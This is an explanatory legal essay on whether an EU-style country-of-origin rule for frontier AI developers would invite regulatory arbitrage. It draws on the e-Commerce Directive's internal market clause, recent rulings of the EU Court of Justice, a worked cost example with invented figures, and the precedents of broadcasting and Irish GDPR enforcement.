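# Country-of-origin rules for AI developers: regulatory arbitrage and the establishment test

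## What is a country-of-origin rule, and why ask about it for AI developers?

A country-of-origin rule subjects a company only to the law of the state where it is established, wherever its customers are. The best-known example is the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), usually called the e-Commerce Directive. Its Article 3, the internal market clause, makes each member state responsible for regulating the online services of companies established on its territory and, with exceptions, stops other member states from adding requirements. An online company established in Dublin can therefore serve customers in Lisbon and Warsaw while following only Irish law on many matters.

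Governments are working out who should regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One possible answer is a country-of-origin rule. No such rule applies specifically to frontier models today, so the idea is still a proposal, modelled on existing EU law.

The proposal raises the questions of whether frontier developers would settle in lenient states, and whether anyone could say where a developer is when its computing runs in several countries at once. Some developers probably would settle in lenient states, though less by moving their laboratories than by choosing where to put the subsidiary that the law treats as their home. Under the Directive's test, a company is located where it has a fixed establishment, meaning a lasting base from which it actually pursues its business. The test disregards the location of servers, so it should give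 an answer in most cases, but it is difficult to apply when a company has several real offices that share the work. Both answers are provisional because Europe has a quarter of a century of experience with web shops and platforms under the Directive, but very little with AI developers.

### Whose law applies

Lawyers call the fact that ties a company to one state's law a connecting factor. It can be the location of the registered office, staff, servers or customers, and much of the dispute about regulating online business is over which of these should count. In modern times the dominant factor has been territory, meaning that a state's law covers what happens on its soil. Ryngaert (2014) points out in *Jurisdiction* that before strong states with clear borders existed, law often followed people, and members of a tribe remained under its law wherever they went. A country-of-origin rule is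 somewhat similar, since the company remains under its home law in every market.

Suppose a developer has its head office and researchers in state A, rents servers in state B, and sells subscriptions to customers in state C. Under a country-of-origin rule, the developer follows the law of A, its home state, and C, a host state, must admit the service on that basis. Under a market rule, the developer must follow the law of every state where it offers its product, including C. Neither rule lets B regulate the developer merely because the servers are there, although B can still regulate the data centre's building and electricity use.

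If the developer moves its head office and researchers from state A to state D, a country-of-origin rule immediately changes the law that protects customers in C from A's to D's, even though the product is the same and nobody in C had a say. Under a market rule, C's law still applies, and the developer can escape it only by giving up its customers there. The worry about lenient states comes from this difference.

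According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, international law allows a state to make law for anything with which it has a "genuine connection", and the accepted connections include conduct on its territory, the nationality of the company, and substantial effects inside its borders. A and C would therefore both have authority over the developer in the example. Such overlap is normal, and customary international law has no rule for ranking the two states. Under a country-of-origin rule, host states agree to give up a power they would otherwise have, which helps explain why the best-known one arose among states that already shared a court and much of their law. The preamble to the Directive refers to mutual trust between member states and excludes providers established outside the Union.

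Most frontier AI laws enacted so far depend on the market a developer serves rather than where it is based. The EU AI Act can apply to providers anywhere if there is an impact on the EU market, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) connects with an effort to prevent arbitrage. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws follow the location of the user, so a company in London or Tokyo with Californian users has to comply. By August 2026 three US states had frontier safety statutes and Congress was considering its own measures, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)). A country-of-origin rule would therefore change the current approach as well as fill a gap.

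A country-of-origin rule for AI developers would also mean deciding which companies can benefit from it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are American companies. If the rule copied the Directive's limits, they would benefit only through an establishment in the EU, and they could choose which member state to put it in.

### Making rules and enforcing them

A state can have the power to make rules for a company but not to enforce them. C may pass a law that covers the developer in A, but C's inspectors cannot walk into an office in A and demand documents. In practice, C's options depend on what the developer has within C's reach, such as a subsidiary, a bank account, paying customers, or a service that C's network operators could block. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use, says that when a country acts alone, its rules bind foreign providers only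 if they sell into the territory or operate there, and a determined actor can relocate its computing instead of complying.

Legislators can also separate the two powers on purpose. EU data protection law is common to all member states, but the authority of the state where a company has its main establishment leads on cross-border cases, an arrangement called the one-stop-shop. For general-purpose AI models, the AI Act provides both common rules and a common supervisor, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. What a company gains by moving depends on which arrangement it is under. The table assumes that A, C and D are all EU member states.

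| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | What changes if the developer moves from A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-of-origin rule, as in the e-Commerce Directive | Home state | Home state | The rules and the enforcer |
| Common rules with a lead authority, as in data protection | EU | Mainly the authority of the main establishment | The enforcer |
| Common rules with a central supervisor, as for general-purpose AI models | EU | AI Office | Neither |
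| Market rule of one state | Each state with customers | Each such state, as far as it can reach | Not C's rules, though C may find them harder to enforce |

### Two kinds of regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how one operates to fall under lighter rules or lighter enforcement. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on the term's scope and traces it to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation. Victor Fleischer's much-cited definition, in an abstract on TaxProf Blog (2010), covers deals in which the parties exploit a gap between the economics of a transaction and its regulatory treatment, restructuring it without much altering the economics. Elizabeth Pollman's broader definition, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), covers any structuring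 of activity around gaps or differences in law, including the movement of companies across borders. Fleischer's condition is still a useful check on supposed cases, because the term fits a company that moves only its paperwork better than one that alters the economics by moving its people and investment.

Rule arbitrage is choosing a state for its lighter law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Google Books in *AI regulation* (2025). Google scanned the books in the United States, where it successfully pleaded fair use, a defence in American copyright law. In Europe it avoided liability because copyright law is territorial and the copying had not taken place in the EU, even though Europeans could use the finished service. The scanning closely resembles training an AI model on copyrighted text, and Lancieri and his co-authors call it "training", in quotation marks.

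Enforcement arbitrage is choosing a state because it applies a law more weakly than other states with the same law. The AI Act creates an opening for this through regulatory sandboxes, which member states run so that developers can try out systems under an authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that developers will be drawn to the sandboxes that look less stringent. The same law would apply in all of them. A common rulebook removes the reason for rule arbitrage but not for enforcement arbitrage, so it doesn't resolve the worry about lenient states unless something is done about supervision as well.

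It is hard to tell from outside why a company bases its operations in a particular country. Pollman notes that Facebook managed the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to benefit from low corporate tax, and later transferred them to its American headquarters, which fell under less strict privacy law. The Irish office alone would not show that Facebook was seeking looser privacy rules, but the later transfer looks much more like regulatory arbitrage.

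### What a frontier developer does, and where

To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a program on many thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The program keeps adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and an engineer can copy the files that hold them like any other files. Serving, also known as inference, happens after training. A user sends a request, and a computer that holds a copy of the weights calculates the answer and sends it back over the network. For a popular model, a great many machines do this around the clock.

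Few developers own all the machines they use. Many rent them from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, each of which has data centres in many countries. A developer can rent from several of these companies at once. Its engineers control the rented machines remotely and may never visit the data centres.

An AI developer's researchers may work in one country, a training run may take place in a second, and copies of the weights may answer requests from a dozen more. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer write in an R Street Institute opinion piece, *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* (2026), that a finished model exists in files without "a fixed geographic home". That is right about the files, but the developer may still have a home, because the company that controls them also has managers, employees, contracts and a bank. Whether geography fails for AI depends on which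 connecting factor the law uses. A rule based on the location of the weights would be unworkable, and one based on the location of servers nearly so, because a developer could change which law applies to it by renting servers elsewhere. The e-Commerce Directive avoids this problem, at least on paper, because under its definition of an established provider, the presence and use of technical equipment do not in themselves make an establishment.

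### The case for an origin rule

Proponents want one rulebook and one supervisor. CCIA Europe's *Response to the European Commission’s Digital Fitness Check Consultation* (2026), from an association of computer and internet companies, complains that young firms selling across borders face 27 national compliance regimes, and that authorities in different countries make contradictory requests about the same system. It asks the Commission to enforce the country-of-origin principle across all digital laws and to give enforcement powers exclusively to the lead authority in the state of main establishment. The Irish government's *National Submission to EU Consultation on DSA Package*, written for the talks that led to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, argues that paying for the same compliance many times over badly hurts digital businesses because they tend to operate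 at large scale with low margins. Ireland is not neutral, since it is home to many of the platforms in question, but when France pushed against the principle in 2021, ten countries led by Ireland pushed back (Bertuzzi, 2021).

There is also a public-interest case for the rule. Under the Directive's preamble, the home authority has to protect all citizens of the Union, not just its own, and supervision "at the source of the activity" is supposed to make that protection effective. This argument is serious when applied to AI, because the people who know how a model was trained and tested work at the developer's main offices. A nearby regulator with power to demand records could learn more than twenty distant ones sending questionnaires.

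Frazier and Thierer add an argument specific to AI. Training is so expensive, they write, that even the richest laboratories could not train a model to two standards, let alone fifty, and a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour everywhere. They propose a US federal statute rather than an origin rule, but their complaint about a patchwork of laws is the same. The argument is strong against laws that dictate how a model must behave. It is much weaker against the frontier laws of California and New York, which they describe as mandating disclosures, risk assessments and transparency, because a developer can publish a second safety document without training a second model.

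### The worry about lenient states

Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), fears that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one place will move development to another, and that avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive advantage. He names no developer that has done so. Daniel Holznagel's attack on the origin principle for online platforms, in Verfassungsblog's *Ireland cannot do it alone* (2021), is more concrete. He describes a race to the bottom in which states with "little appetite for enforcement" attract the companies, and he says that very large platforms can cherry-pick their regulator by announcing where they are established. He gives the example of YouTube, which changed its terms of service shortly after the EU strengthened the origin principle for video platforms. From January 2019, its provider was Google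 Ireland Limited instead of the American company.

Lancieri and colleagues explain why a state might want to be lenient. A company that moves to a low-regulation state brings well-paid jobs and exports, and so shares part of its gain with that state, while the harm from weak regulation falls largely on people elsewhere. The home state then has a reason to keep its rules light, and its neighbours have a reason to match them. A country-of-origin rule strengthens this incentive because customers everywhere depend on an authority that answers to voters in one state.

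Lancieri and his co-authors also observe that evasion seems relatively rare, even among firms with digital products. They attribute this partly to firms expecting governments to respond by extending their laws beyond their borders, as competition authorities did with foreign cartels. A country-of-origin rule prevents host states from responding this way, apart from any exceptions it allows. The rarity of evasion under market rules is therefore poor evidence of how developers would behave under an origin rule.

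A better reason for calm is Pollman's observation that law comes in bundles. A company that wants a state's light regulation also gets its taxes, its workforce and its distance from investors, and California has kept its technology companies despite high taxes and costs. Whether a developer can choose a state's law without the rest depends on the connecting factor, meaning whatever ties a company to that law. If a registered office is enough, the developer can do so for the price of some legal work. If the rule requires a real base where people do the work, choosing a lenient state means moving a good part of the company.

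## What does the e-Commerce Directive's clause require, and what can other states still do?

How much a developer could gain by choosing a lenient home state depends on how much of other states' law it would avoid. Under Article 3 of the e-Commerce Directive, it would avoid most of it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, read Article 3 strictly in judgments of 2023, 2024 and 2026. Host states now have almost no power to impose general rules on online services established elsewhere in the EU. They can still act against one service at a time, within narrow limits, and they have more freedom in a few fields that the clause leaves out, such as copyright.

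### The home state's duty and the ban on host states

The clause covers "information society services", the EU's term for services normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the individual request of the user. A chatbot subscription fits this definition. A free chatbot probably does too, because the preamble extends the term to services that are free to users, such as search tools, if the provider runs them as an economic activity.

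Article 3(1) requires the home state to ensure that the online services of providers established on its territory comply with its national law. Under Articles 19 and 20, it must also have adequate means of supervision and investigation, help other member states that ask for information, and set penalties that deter. The Directive harmonises a few subjects, such as electronic contracts and commercial communications, but on most others it sets no minimum standard for the home state's law. If Ireland had no rules on chatbot safety, its authorities would have none to enforce against a chatbot provider established in Dublin.

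Article 3(2) forbids host states from restricting services from another member state for reasons within the coordinated field, meaning the national requirements to which the clause applies. Any additional obligation a host state imposes in that field counts as a restriction, even if it does not block the service.

### How wide the coordinated field is

Article 2(h) defines the coordinated field as the requirements in national law that apply to online services or their providers, whether the requirements are general or specific to online services. It includes conditions for starting a service, such as qualifications, authorisation and notification, and conditions for running one, such as rules on the provider's behaviour, the quality and content of the service, advertising, contracts and liability. It excludes requirements on goods as such, on the delivery of goods, and on services that are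 not electronic.

Italy tested the limits of this definition with fairly light administrative duties. In 2020 and 2021 it extended its register of communications companies to online intermediaries and search engines, including those established abroad. They had to register, report their share capital, shareholders and directors, update the information every year, and pay a contribution, set at 0.15% of their Italian revenue for 2021. Airbnb and Google, established in Ireland, and Amazon, established in Luxembourg, were among the companies that sued. Italy argued that the duties fell outside the coordinated field because companies could start and continue their services without registering, and because the information and money were used only for supervision.

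The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 30 May 2024* (2024) rejected both arguments. A company that skips the register may be able to operate in practice, but not lawfully, and it has to comply with an obligation whatever the obligation's purpose. The Czech government suggested that the effects on trade might be too uncertain and indirect to matter. The Court answered that requirements in the coordinated field by definition regulate access to an online activity or its exercise, so small burdens are not exempt. Italy's stated aim of enforcing an EU regulation on fairness towards business users did not change the outcome.

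This is probably the most consequential of the rulings for AI. A host state could not require a chatbot provider from another member state to join a register of AI companies or file a yearly safety report, unless the host state met the conditions for an exception. A clause like Article 3 would prevent a host state from applying even disclosure laws as mild as those of California and New York to a developer established elsewhere.

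A state cannot avoid the clause by using criminal law either. French law punishes anyone who makes pornography accessible to minors with up to three years in prison and a fine of €75,000, even if visitors to the site declared that they were adults. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025* (Szpunar, 2025), written to advise the Court, describes how a 2020 law added an enforcement procedure. The president of Arcom, the French media regulator, can send a publisher a formal notice to keep minors out. If the publisher has not complied after 15 days, the president can ask a Paris court to cut off access to the site. Arcom sent such notices to WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, two Prague companies that run pornographic websites. The companies asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree behind the procedure.

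The Conseil d'État sent its questions to the EU Court of Justice together with a second case, which concerns Coyote System, a French company whose navigation service lets drivers report what they see on the road. A French decree lets the authorities ban such services from passing on reports of certain police checks within a radius of at most ten kilometres, for up to two or twelve hours depending on the kind of check.

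On 16 June 2026 the Grand Chamber, the large formation of the Court that hears important cases, ruled on both. According to the monthly case-law digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the coordinated field extends beyond the subjects that the Directive harmonises. It can include criminal law and laws on public policy or security, provided they set requirements for starting or running an online service. PPC Land's *EU court rules states can force age checks on foreign porn sites* reports the Court's reasoning that a state could otherwise evade the clause by putting a restriction into its criminal code. Both French measures therefore fell inside the field, and applying them to providers established in other member states was a restriction that needed a justification.

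The clause limits only national law. The preamble allows later EU legislation, so the AI Act's common rules apply to a developer whichever member state is its home. EU legislation does not necessarily displace the clause, though. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) notes that the Digital Services Act expressly preserved Article 3, so national laws restricting online services from other member states must still pass the same test.

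### The fields left out

The Directive does not apply at all to the subjects listed in Article 1(5), which are taxation, data protection, cartel law, gambling, the work of notaries and representation in court. An Annex exempts further fields from Article 3, including copyright and industrial property, contractual obligations in consumer contracts, electronic money, parts of insurance and investment fund law, and whether companies may send unsolicited commercial email.

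Two of these, data protection and copyright, concern the material developers use to train their models. Data protection has its own arrangement for cross-border cases, the one-stop-shop. The Directive has no such arrangement for copyright, so a host state may apply its own copyright law to a developer established in another member state. This could be of limited use to authors because copyright is territorial, and a developer that copied its training data in another country can argue that the host state's law does not cover the copying. The exemption does not settle which country's copyright law governs copies made abroad.

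The consumer exemption also lets consumers keep the mandatory contract protections of the state where they live, and the preamble extends this to information about a contract's essential elements that influences the decision to sign. A host state could perhaps use the exemption to make a provider tell subscribers what a chatbot cannot reliably do. It probably could not use the exemption to require safety tests, because those concern how the provider builds and runs the service.

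The other large gap is goods. If a company puts a chatbot in a toy or a car, the clause does not cover the host state's requirements for the toy or the car.

### Acting against one service

Article 3(4) lets a host state restrict a particular service despite the clause, through a measure called a derogation. The measure must be necessary for public policy, public health, public security or consumer protection. Public policy includes prosecuting crime, protecting minors and acting against incitement to hatred, and public security includes national security and defence. The measure must also be proportionate and target "a given information society service" that harms one of these interests or presents "a serious and grave risk" of doing so.

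In the Google Ireland case, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether "a given service" could mean a whole category of services. A 2021 Austrian law required communication platforms, domestic and foreign, to set up procedures for reporting and checking potentially illegal content and to publish regular reports, with fines of up to €10 million. Google, Meta and TikTok objected that their platforms were established in Ireland. According to the Court's press release *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), it held that a host state may not adopt general and abstract measures that apply without distinction to every provider of a category of services. The Court reasoned that such measures would encroach on Ireland's power to regulate, subject platforms to several laws at once, and undermine the mutual trust on which the system rests.

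The 2026 judgment followed this principle but left France an option. A general criminal prohibition cannot bind the Czech companies through the derogation, but a formal notice to a named company can count as a measure against a given service. García Vidal (2026), in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*, describes this as the distinction between general legislation and its specific application. The distinction is a fine one, because Austria had issued individual decisions too. Lacourt (2023), in *CJEU judgment*, reports that the Austrian regulator declared in 2021 that the three companies' services were subject to the law. The difference seems to be that the Austrian decisions confirmed that a general law bound the companies, whereas a French notice follows a finding that minors can get into a particular site and orders its publisher to fix that.

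The Conseil d'État had doubted whether measures against individual publishers would be enough to protect children, and asked whether a general principle of EU law might allow general measures. The Court did not allow them on that basis. Having to act against publishers one by one makes pornography harder to regulate because there are so many of them. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so a regulator could quickly write to them all.

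Evidence is the harder problem for a state worried about AI. A regulator can see that a pornographic site has no age check, but some of the harms governments fear from frontier models have not happened yet, and developers hold much of the information about them internally. After the Airbnb ruling, a host state cannot routinely require every provider to hand over such information. It would have to test the public version of the model, ask the home state for information, or rely on outside researchers.

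Proportionality was easier for France to show than it might be for a state acting on AI. According to the Court of Justice, age verification is proportionate where the provider has not taken the measures to protect minors that the EU's audiovisual media directive already calls for. A host state could use the same reasoning if it asked a chatbot provider for tests of a kind already required at EU level. If it required a new kind of test, it would have to justify that test without relying on an existing EU requirement.

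Before acting, the host state must ask the home state to take measures. It may act only if the home state does nothing or too little, and only after notifying the home state and the European Commission of its intention. In urgent cases, Article 3(5) lets the host state act first, but it must then notify both as soon as possible and explain the urgency. Under Article 3(6), the Commission examines the measure without suspending it, and asks the state to refrain or stop if it finds a breach of EU law.

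Osborne Clarke notes that if a state skips the notification, it cannot enforce its measure against the company. The Court's 2026 judgment confirmed the route but left the Conseil d'État to determine whether France had met all the conditions. Court proceedings and criminal investigations are exempt from the request and the notification, though the other conditions still apply.

### A host state that wants safety tests

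Suppose Portugal wants safety tests from a chatbot provider established in Ireland. Leaving aside any limits the AI Act sets on national legislation, Portugal may pass a general law requiring tests from every chatbot provider established in Portugal. It cannot apply that law to the Irish provider, or make that provider register or file test results instead. Portuguese providers could then face stricter rules than an Irish competitor serving the same customers, which gives Portugal a reason not to pass the law.

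What the general law can usefully do is empower a regulator to issue individual decisions, as the French law did. The regulator would then proceed in this order:

1. It gathers evidence about this chatbot and ties it to one of the permitted grounds. Records of the chatbot coaching teenagers in self-harm would fall under the protection of minors. Detailed help with making a nerve agent would fall under public security. A general belief that chatbots are dangerous would not be enough.
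2. It works out a measure that fits the evidence, such as tests for that particular hazard and a correction of the failures they reveal. A full audit of the company would be hard to defend as proportionate.
3. It asks Ireland to act. The Directive sets no deadline for Ireland's answer.
4. If Ireland does not act, or its measures are inadequate, the regulator notifies Ireland and the Commission that it intends to act itself.
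5. It addresses a decision to the provider by name. The provider can challenge the decision in the Portuguese courts, which can refer questions to the Court of Justice.

If the nerve agent instructions are already circulating, the regulator can probably claim urgency, issue its decision at once and send the notifications straight afterwards. Either way, Portugal can act only against a particular chatbot in which somebody has already found a problem, or can at least show a serious risk of one. The clause does not allow a standing programme of tests for all foreign chatbots.

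### Could any state require a licence?

Article 4 would be an obstacle if Portugal wanted to see test results before a chatbot reached its market, because it forbids member states to make an online service subject to prior authorisation or "any other requirement having equivalent effect". The ban also binds the home state, so Ireland could not require a licence for online chatbots from providers established there.

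Article 4 makes an exception for authorisation schemes that do not target online services specifically and exclusively. A licence for all highly capable AI models, whether a company offers them over the internet, installs them on a customer's machines or uses them in its own factory, has a fair claim to that exception, but a licence for "chatbots offered to the public online" does not. A scheme allowed by Article 4 must still comply with Article 3, which covers authorisation because Article 2(h) lists it among the requirements in the coordinated field. Each state could therefore license only the online providers established on its own territory. If a lenient state required no licence, developers established there could serve the whole EU without one.

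A duty to wait for a regulator's approval is plainly an authorisation requirement, but a duty to run tests and publish the results is not, because the provider can launch without anybody's consent. A duty to submit results and wait thirty days would probably have "equivalent effect" under Article 4 if the regulator could extend the wait. The derogation in Article 3(4) does not obviously let a state require authorisation, since it permits departures from Article 3(2) and does not mention Article 4. On that wording, Portugal could order a named provider to correct a dangerous chatbot, but could not require the provider to get Portuguese approval for every new version.

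Article 4 is addressed to the member states, so it does not stop the EU from creating a licence through its own legislation. Anyone who wants both a country-of-origin rule and licences for frontier models would have to write the licence into the common rules or leave Article 4 out when copying the Directive.

### Duties on training

Some rules proposed for frontier developers apply before a service exists, such as a duty to report a large training run or to secure the weights against theft. It is unclear whether these duties fall within the coordinated field, and none of the three rulings concerned anything similar.

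The case for leaving training rules out of the coordinated field starts with the definition of the service. Training happens without a customer and at nobody's request, and a company may train a model that it never offers to anyone. Under the preamble, the coordinated field covers only requirements on online activities, such as online information, advertising, shopping and contracting. Training resembles manufacturing more than any of these, and the Directive leaves requirements on goods to the ordinary rules.

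However, Article 2(h) covers requirements on providers as well as on services, and "the behaviour of the service provider" is a broad phrase. The Italian duties to disclose shareholders and directors had little to do with how Airbnb's website worked, but the Court still counted them as requirements on the exercise of the service. Sousa (2026), in *CJEU*, a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, reads the 2026 judgment as interpreting the field broadly, so that it includes general legislation such as road traffic law where it governs an online service.

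Whether a duty falls within the coordinated field most plausibly depends on what triggers it. Suppose Portugal lets a chatbot be offered there only if its developer trained the model in a certain way. That is a condition for offering an online service, so it belongs in the coordinated field even though it concerns training. If Portugal instead requires anyone who trains a very large model on its territory to report it, whether or not they ever offer a service, the duty probably falls outside the field. Portugal could then apply it to an Irish company, subject to the EU treaties' general rules on free movement. But the duty would cover only training in Portugal, and a developer that rents its machines can train elsewhere.

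When a company publishes weights for download, the website that offers them is an online service, but Article 2(h) does not settle whether the file is a good or still part of the service once it runs on a customer's own computer. If it counts as a good, host states have much more freedom to regulate it, and the clause would give less protection to a developer that publishes its weights than to one that keeps them on its own servers.

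### Evasion, and companies from outside the EU

Recital 57 of the Directive cites settled case law under which a member state may still take measures against a provider established elsewhere, if the provider directs all or most of its activity to that state and chose its establishment to evade the law there. This could cover a company that moves from Paris to Luxembourg and keeps selling mainly to the French, but it would rarely cover a frontier developer, which offers the same chatbot in every member state and directs most of its activity to none of them. Even a developer that chose the most lenient state in the EU to escape stricter law elsewhere would fall outside the recital if its customers were spread widely enough. The host state would also have to prove the motive, and a company can usually cite taxes, language or staff as other reasons for its choice.

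Recital 58 matters more for today's industry, because it excludes providers established outside the EU from the Directive, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *E-commerce* (2024), Expedia was the only claimant in the Italian litigation that did not invoke the freedom to provide services, because it is established in the United States.

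Expedia still had some protection under EU law. Inside Privacy's *CJEU upholds country of origin principle for online service providers* reports that the Court also examined the Italian measures under the EU regulation on fairness towards business users. It held that a national authority may gather information under that regulation only if the information has a sufficiently direct link with the regulation's objective. This protection exists only where there is an EU law on the subject. It limits what a state does in the name of that law, but it does not make the company answerable to a single home state.

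An American developer that serves Europeans directly from California is therefore subject to the general law of every member state, as far as other EU law allows. Portugal could apply its testing law to that developer in full, and the other 26 states could apply their own laws. If the developer instead provides the service from an establishment in Ireland, Portugal is limited to making individual decisions and asking Ireland to act. The Irish office has to be a fixed establishment under Article 2(c), but it can replace up to 27 sets of national rules with one.

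A Chinese developer with no European office does not get this benefit but may not need it, since Portugal would struggle to collect a fine in China. The clause therefore most helps foreign companies that already have staff and assets that European authorities can reach, and it lets those companies choose which country supervises them.

A country-of-origin rule that also covered developers established outside the EU would have to abandon recital 58, which excludes providers established in third countries. Portugal would then have to admit a chatbot because it complied with Californian or Chinese law. If Portugal objected, there would be no Commission to notify and no common court to decide the dispute.

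## When does home-state supervision lead firms to choose a lenient state?

Under the internal market clause, companies have a regulatory incentive to choose the most lenient home state only if three conditions hold. The states must differ in their rules or in how firmly they enforce them. The connecting factor must be cheap to move. And the company must keep its access to customers in the stricter states after it moves.

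### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer sells its chatbot across the EU from a strict state, where compliance costs it €40m a year. In a lenient state, compliance would cost €5m a year. Under a country-of-origin rule, the developer could move to the lenient state and keep all its customers, so it would save €35m a year.

Suppose a company's legal home depends on where its real staff work. The developer then has to move managers and engineers to the lenient state, which costs €60m once and another €10m every year in higher pay, travel and duplicated offices. After those yearly costs, the move saves €25m a year and pays for itself in 2.4 years. Many boards would accept that, but they would want to know whether the lenient law will last, because a new government in that state could end the saving in the third year.

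If a registered office is enough for establishment, a firm needs only a shell company, which costs €2m to set up. At €35m a year, it pays back in about three weeks, so it hardly matters how long the lenient law lasts.

Under a market rule, the developer pays €40m whether or not it moves, so moving its staff would only add costs of €60m at first and €10m a year after that.

The example changes for a company from outside the EU that has to open its first European office. If a staffed office costs the same in both states, the company saves €35m from the first year by choosing the lenient one. A rule that requires real staff therefore deters a company already settled in the strict state much more than it deters a newcomer, and most frontier developers would be newcomers.

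### What a common rulebook changes

If the EU replaces the national laws with a single law that costs €40m a year to follow properly in either state, the developer no longer saves money from differences in the rules. But the authority in the lenient state rarely inspects anyone and accepts minimal paperwork, so the developer can spend only €25m a year there on compliance and expected fines, which still saves it €15m a year.

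A shell company would pay for itself in about seven weeks, but moving real staff would take twelve years to do so, because €10m of the €15m would go on the yearly cost of being there.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Yearly saving in the lenient state | Payback on moving staff | Payback on a shell company |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws, country-of-origin rule | €35m | 2.4 years | About three weeks |
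| Common law, enforced by the home state | €15m | 12 years | About seven weeks |
| Common law, enforced by an EU body | None | Never | Never |
| Market rule | None | Never | Never |

A common rulebook and a requirement for real staff give companies already settled in a strict state little reason to move, unless enforcement differs very widely between states. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes probably create only a small difference. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, member states set them up early partly to attract AI businesses. But a sandbox cannot relax the Act's requirements, and taking part doesn't create a presumption that a system complies. A developer that chose a state for its friendly sandbox would gain easier access to advice and perhaps some time.

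It is hard to measure how much more lenient one state is than another. Comparing their statutes is easy, but an authority that issues few fines may be lax, short of staff, or supervising careful companies. Three sectors in which the EU has used home-state supervision give some idea of how this works in practice.

### Broadcasting

A 1989 EU directive, since replaced by the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, set a country-of-origin rule for television, under which a channel's home state supervises it and the other states must let their residents receive it. Two cases from the 1990s set the limits of this rule.

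TV10, a Luxembourg company, planned in 1989 to broadcast by cable to the Netherlands, where the law then kept domestic broadcasting largely for non-commercial organisations. The Dutch media authority found that Dutch people ran most of the company and that TV10 aimed its programmes at the Dutch public. It concluded that TV10 had gone to Luxembourg to avoid Dutch law. In 1994 the EU Court of Justice held that, under the treaty's freedom to provide services, a state may treat a foreign broadcaster as a domestic one if the broadcaster directs its activity wholly or mainly at that state and established itself abroad to avoid the state's rules. Recital 57 of the e-Commerce Directive follows the same principle.

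VT4 had its registered office in London, held a British licence, and broadcast to Flanders in Dutch. In 1995 the Flemish government refused it access to the cable networks because another channel, VTM, had the exclusive right to run commercial television for the Flemish public. VT4 won in 1997, when the Court held that a broadcaster with establishments in several states belongs to the one where it has the centre of its activities, in particular where its staff decide on programme policy and put together the final schedule. VT4 aimed all its broadcasts at Flanders, but this did not show that it was established there.

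A host state can therefore stop a broadcaster that has moved to evade its law, but foreign customers alone don't prove evasion. Supporters of the country-of-origin rule can also fairly point out that, three weeks after the VT4 judgment, the European Commission decided that VTM's exclusive right to broadcast television advertising in Flanders was contrary to EU law. The rule that VT4 escaped by being in London protected the incumbent more than it protected viewers.

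EU legislators later added an anti-circumvention procedure to the broadcasting directive. A state with stricter rules than the minimum can complain to the home state about a channel directed wholly or mostly at its territory. The home state must then ask the channel to comply with those rules and report back within two months. If the result is unsatisfactory, the complaining state may act itself, but it must first produce evidence of circumvention, hear the broadcaster, and wait for Commission approval, which normally takes up to three months.

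Sweden tried to enforce its alcohol advertising ban against two broadcasters that showed alcohol advertisements to Swedes from Britain. The Commission refused approval in January 2018 because Sweden had not shown that the companies had established themselves in Britain to get around the ban. Later that year, EU legislators lightened the burden of proof. A state must now provide evidence that makes circumvention reasonably clear, but it no longer has to prove the broadcaster's intent.

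Even with a lighter burden of proof, the complaining state still depends on the Commission, and the Court of Justice has been strict with states that press home authorities in other ways. *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* (Cole, 2026) summarises an April 2026 judgment against Hungary. A 2021 Hungarian law restricted programmes that portray homosexuality or gender reassignment to minors, and required the national media council to ask the home states of foreign channels to act against breaches. The Court found that requiring these requests violated the directive's rules on jurisdiction and free reception. The case shows that a strict host state isn't always the one protecting the public.

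Britain was home to many channels aimed at other countries. The usual defence was that London had studios, experienced staff, an advertising industry and a regulator that handled licences predictably. Brexit then removed one of the three conditions, market access, and left the other two much as they were. From 2021 a British licence no longer gave access to EU audiences under the directive, and broadcasters arranged EU licences before then. Discovery, for example, announced in 2019 that it would seek Dutch licences for its pay channels. British rules had not become stricter. The companies moved their licences to keep access to the EU market, which suggests that this access mattered more to them than the details of British regulation.

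### Ireland and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, fits the second row of the table, with one law and home-state enforcement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and others because their European headquarters are in Ireland. If home-state supervision leads to weak enforcement, it should be visible in the Irish record.

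Ireland's enforcement record looked weak for some years. The privacy group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect, and Ireland finished the cases at the end of 2022, more than four and a half years later. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. In December 2020 Ireland announced its first fine against a large technology company in a cross-border case, €450,000 for Twitter. The same month the French authority fined Google €100m and Amazon €35m over cookies, under a separate EU law that has no one-stop-shop. The offences were different, so the amounts aren't directly comparable, but the French authority could act without waiting for another country's regulator.

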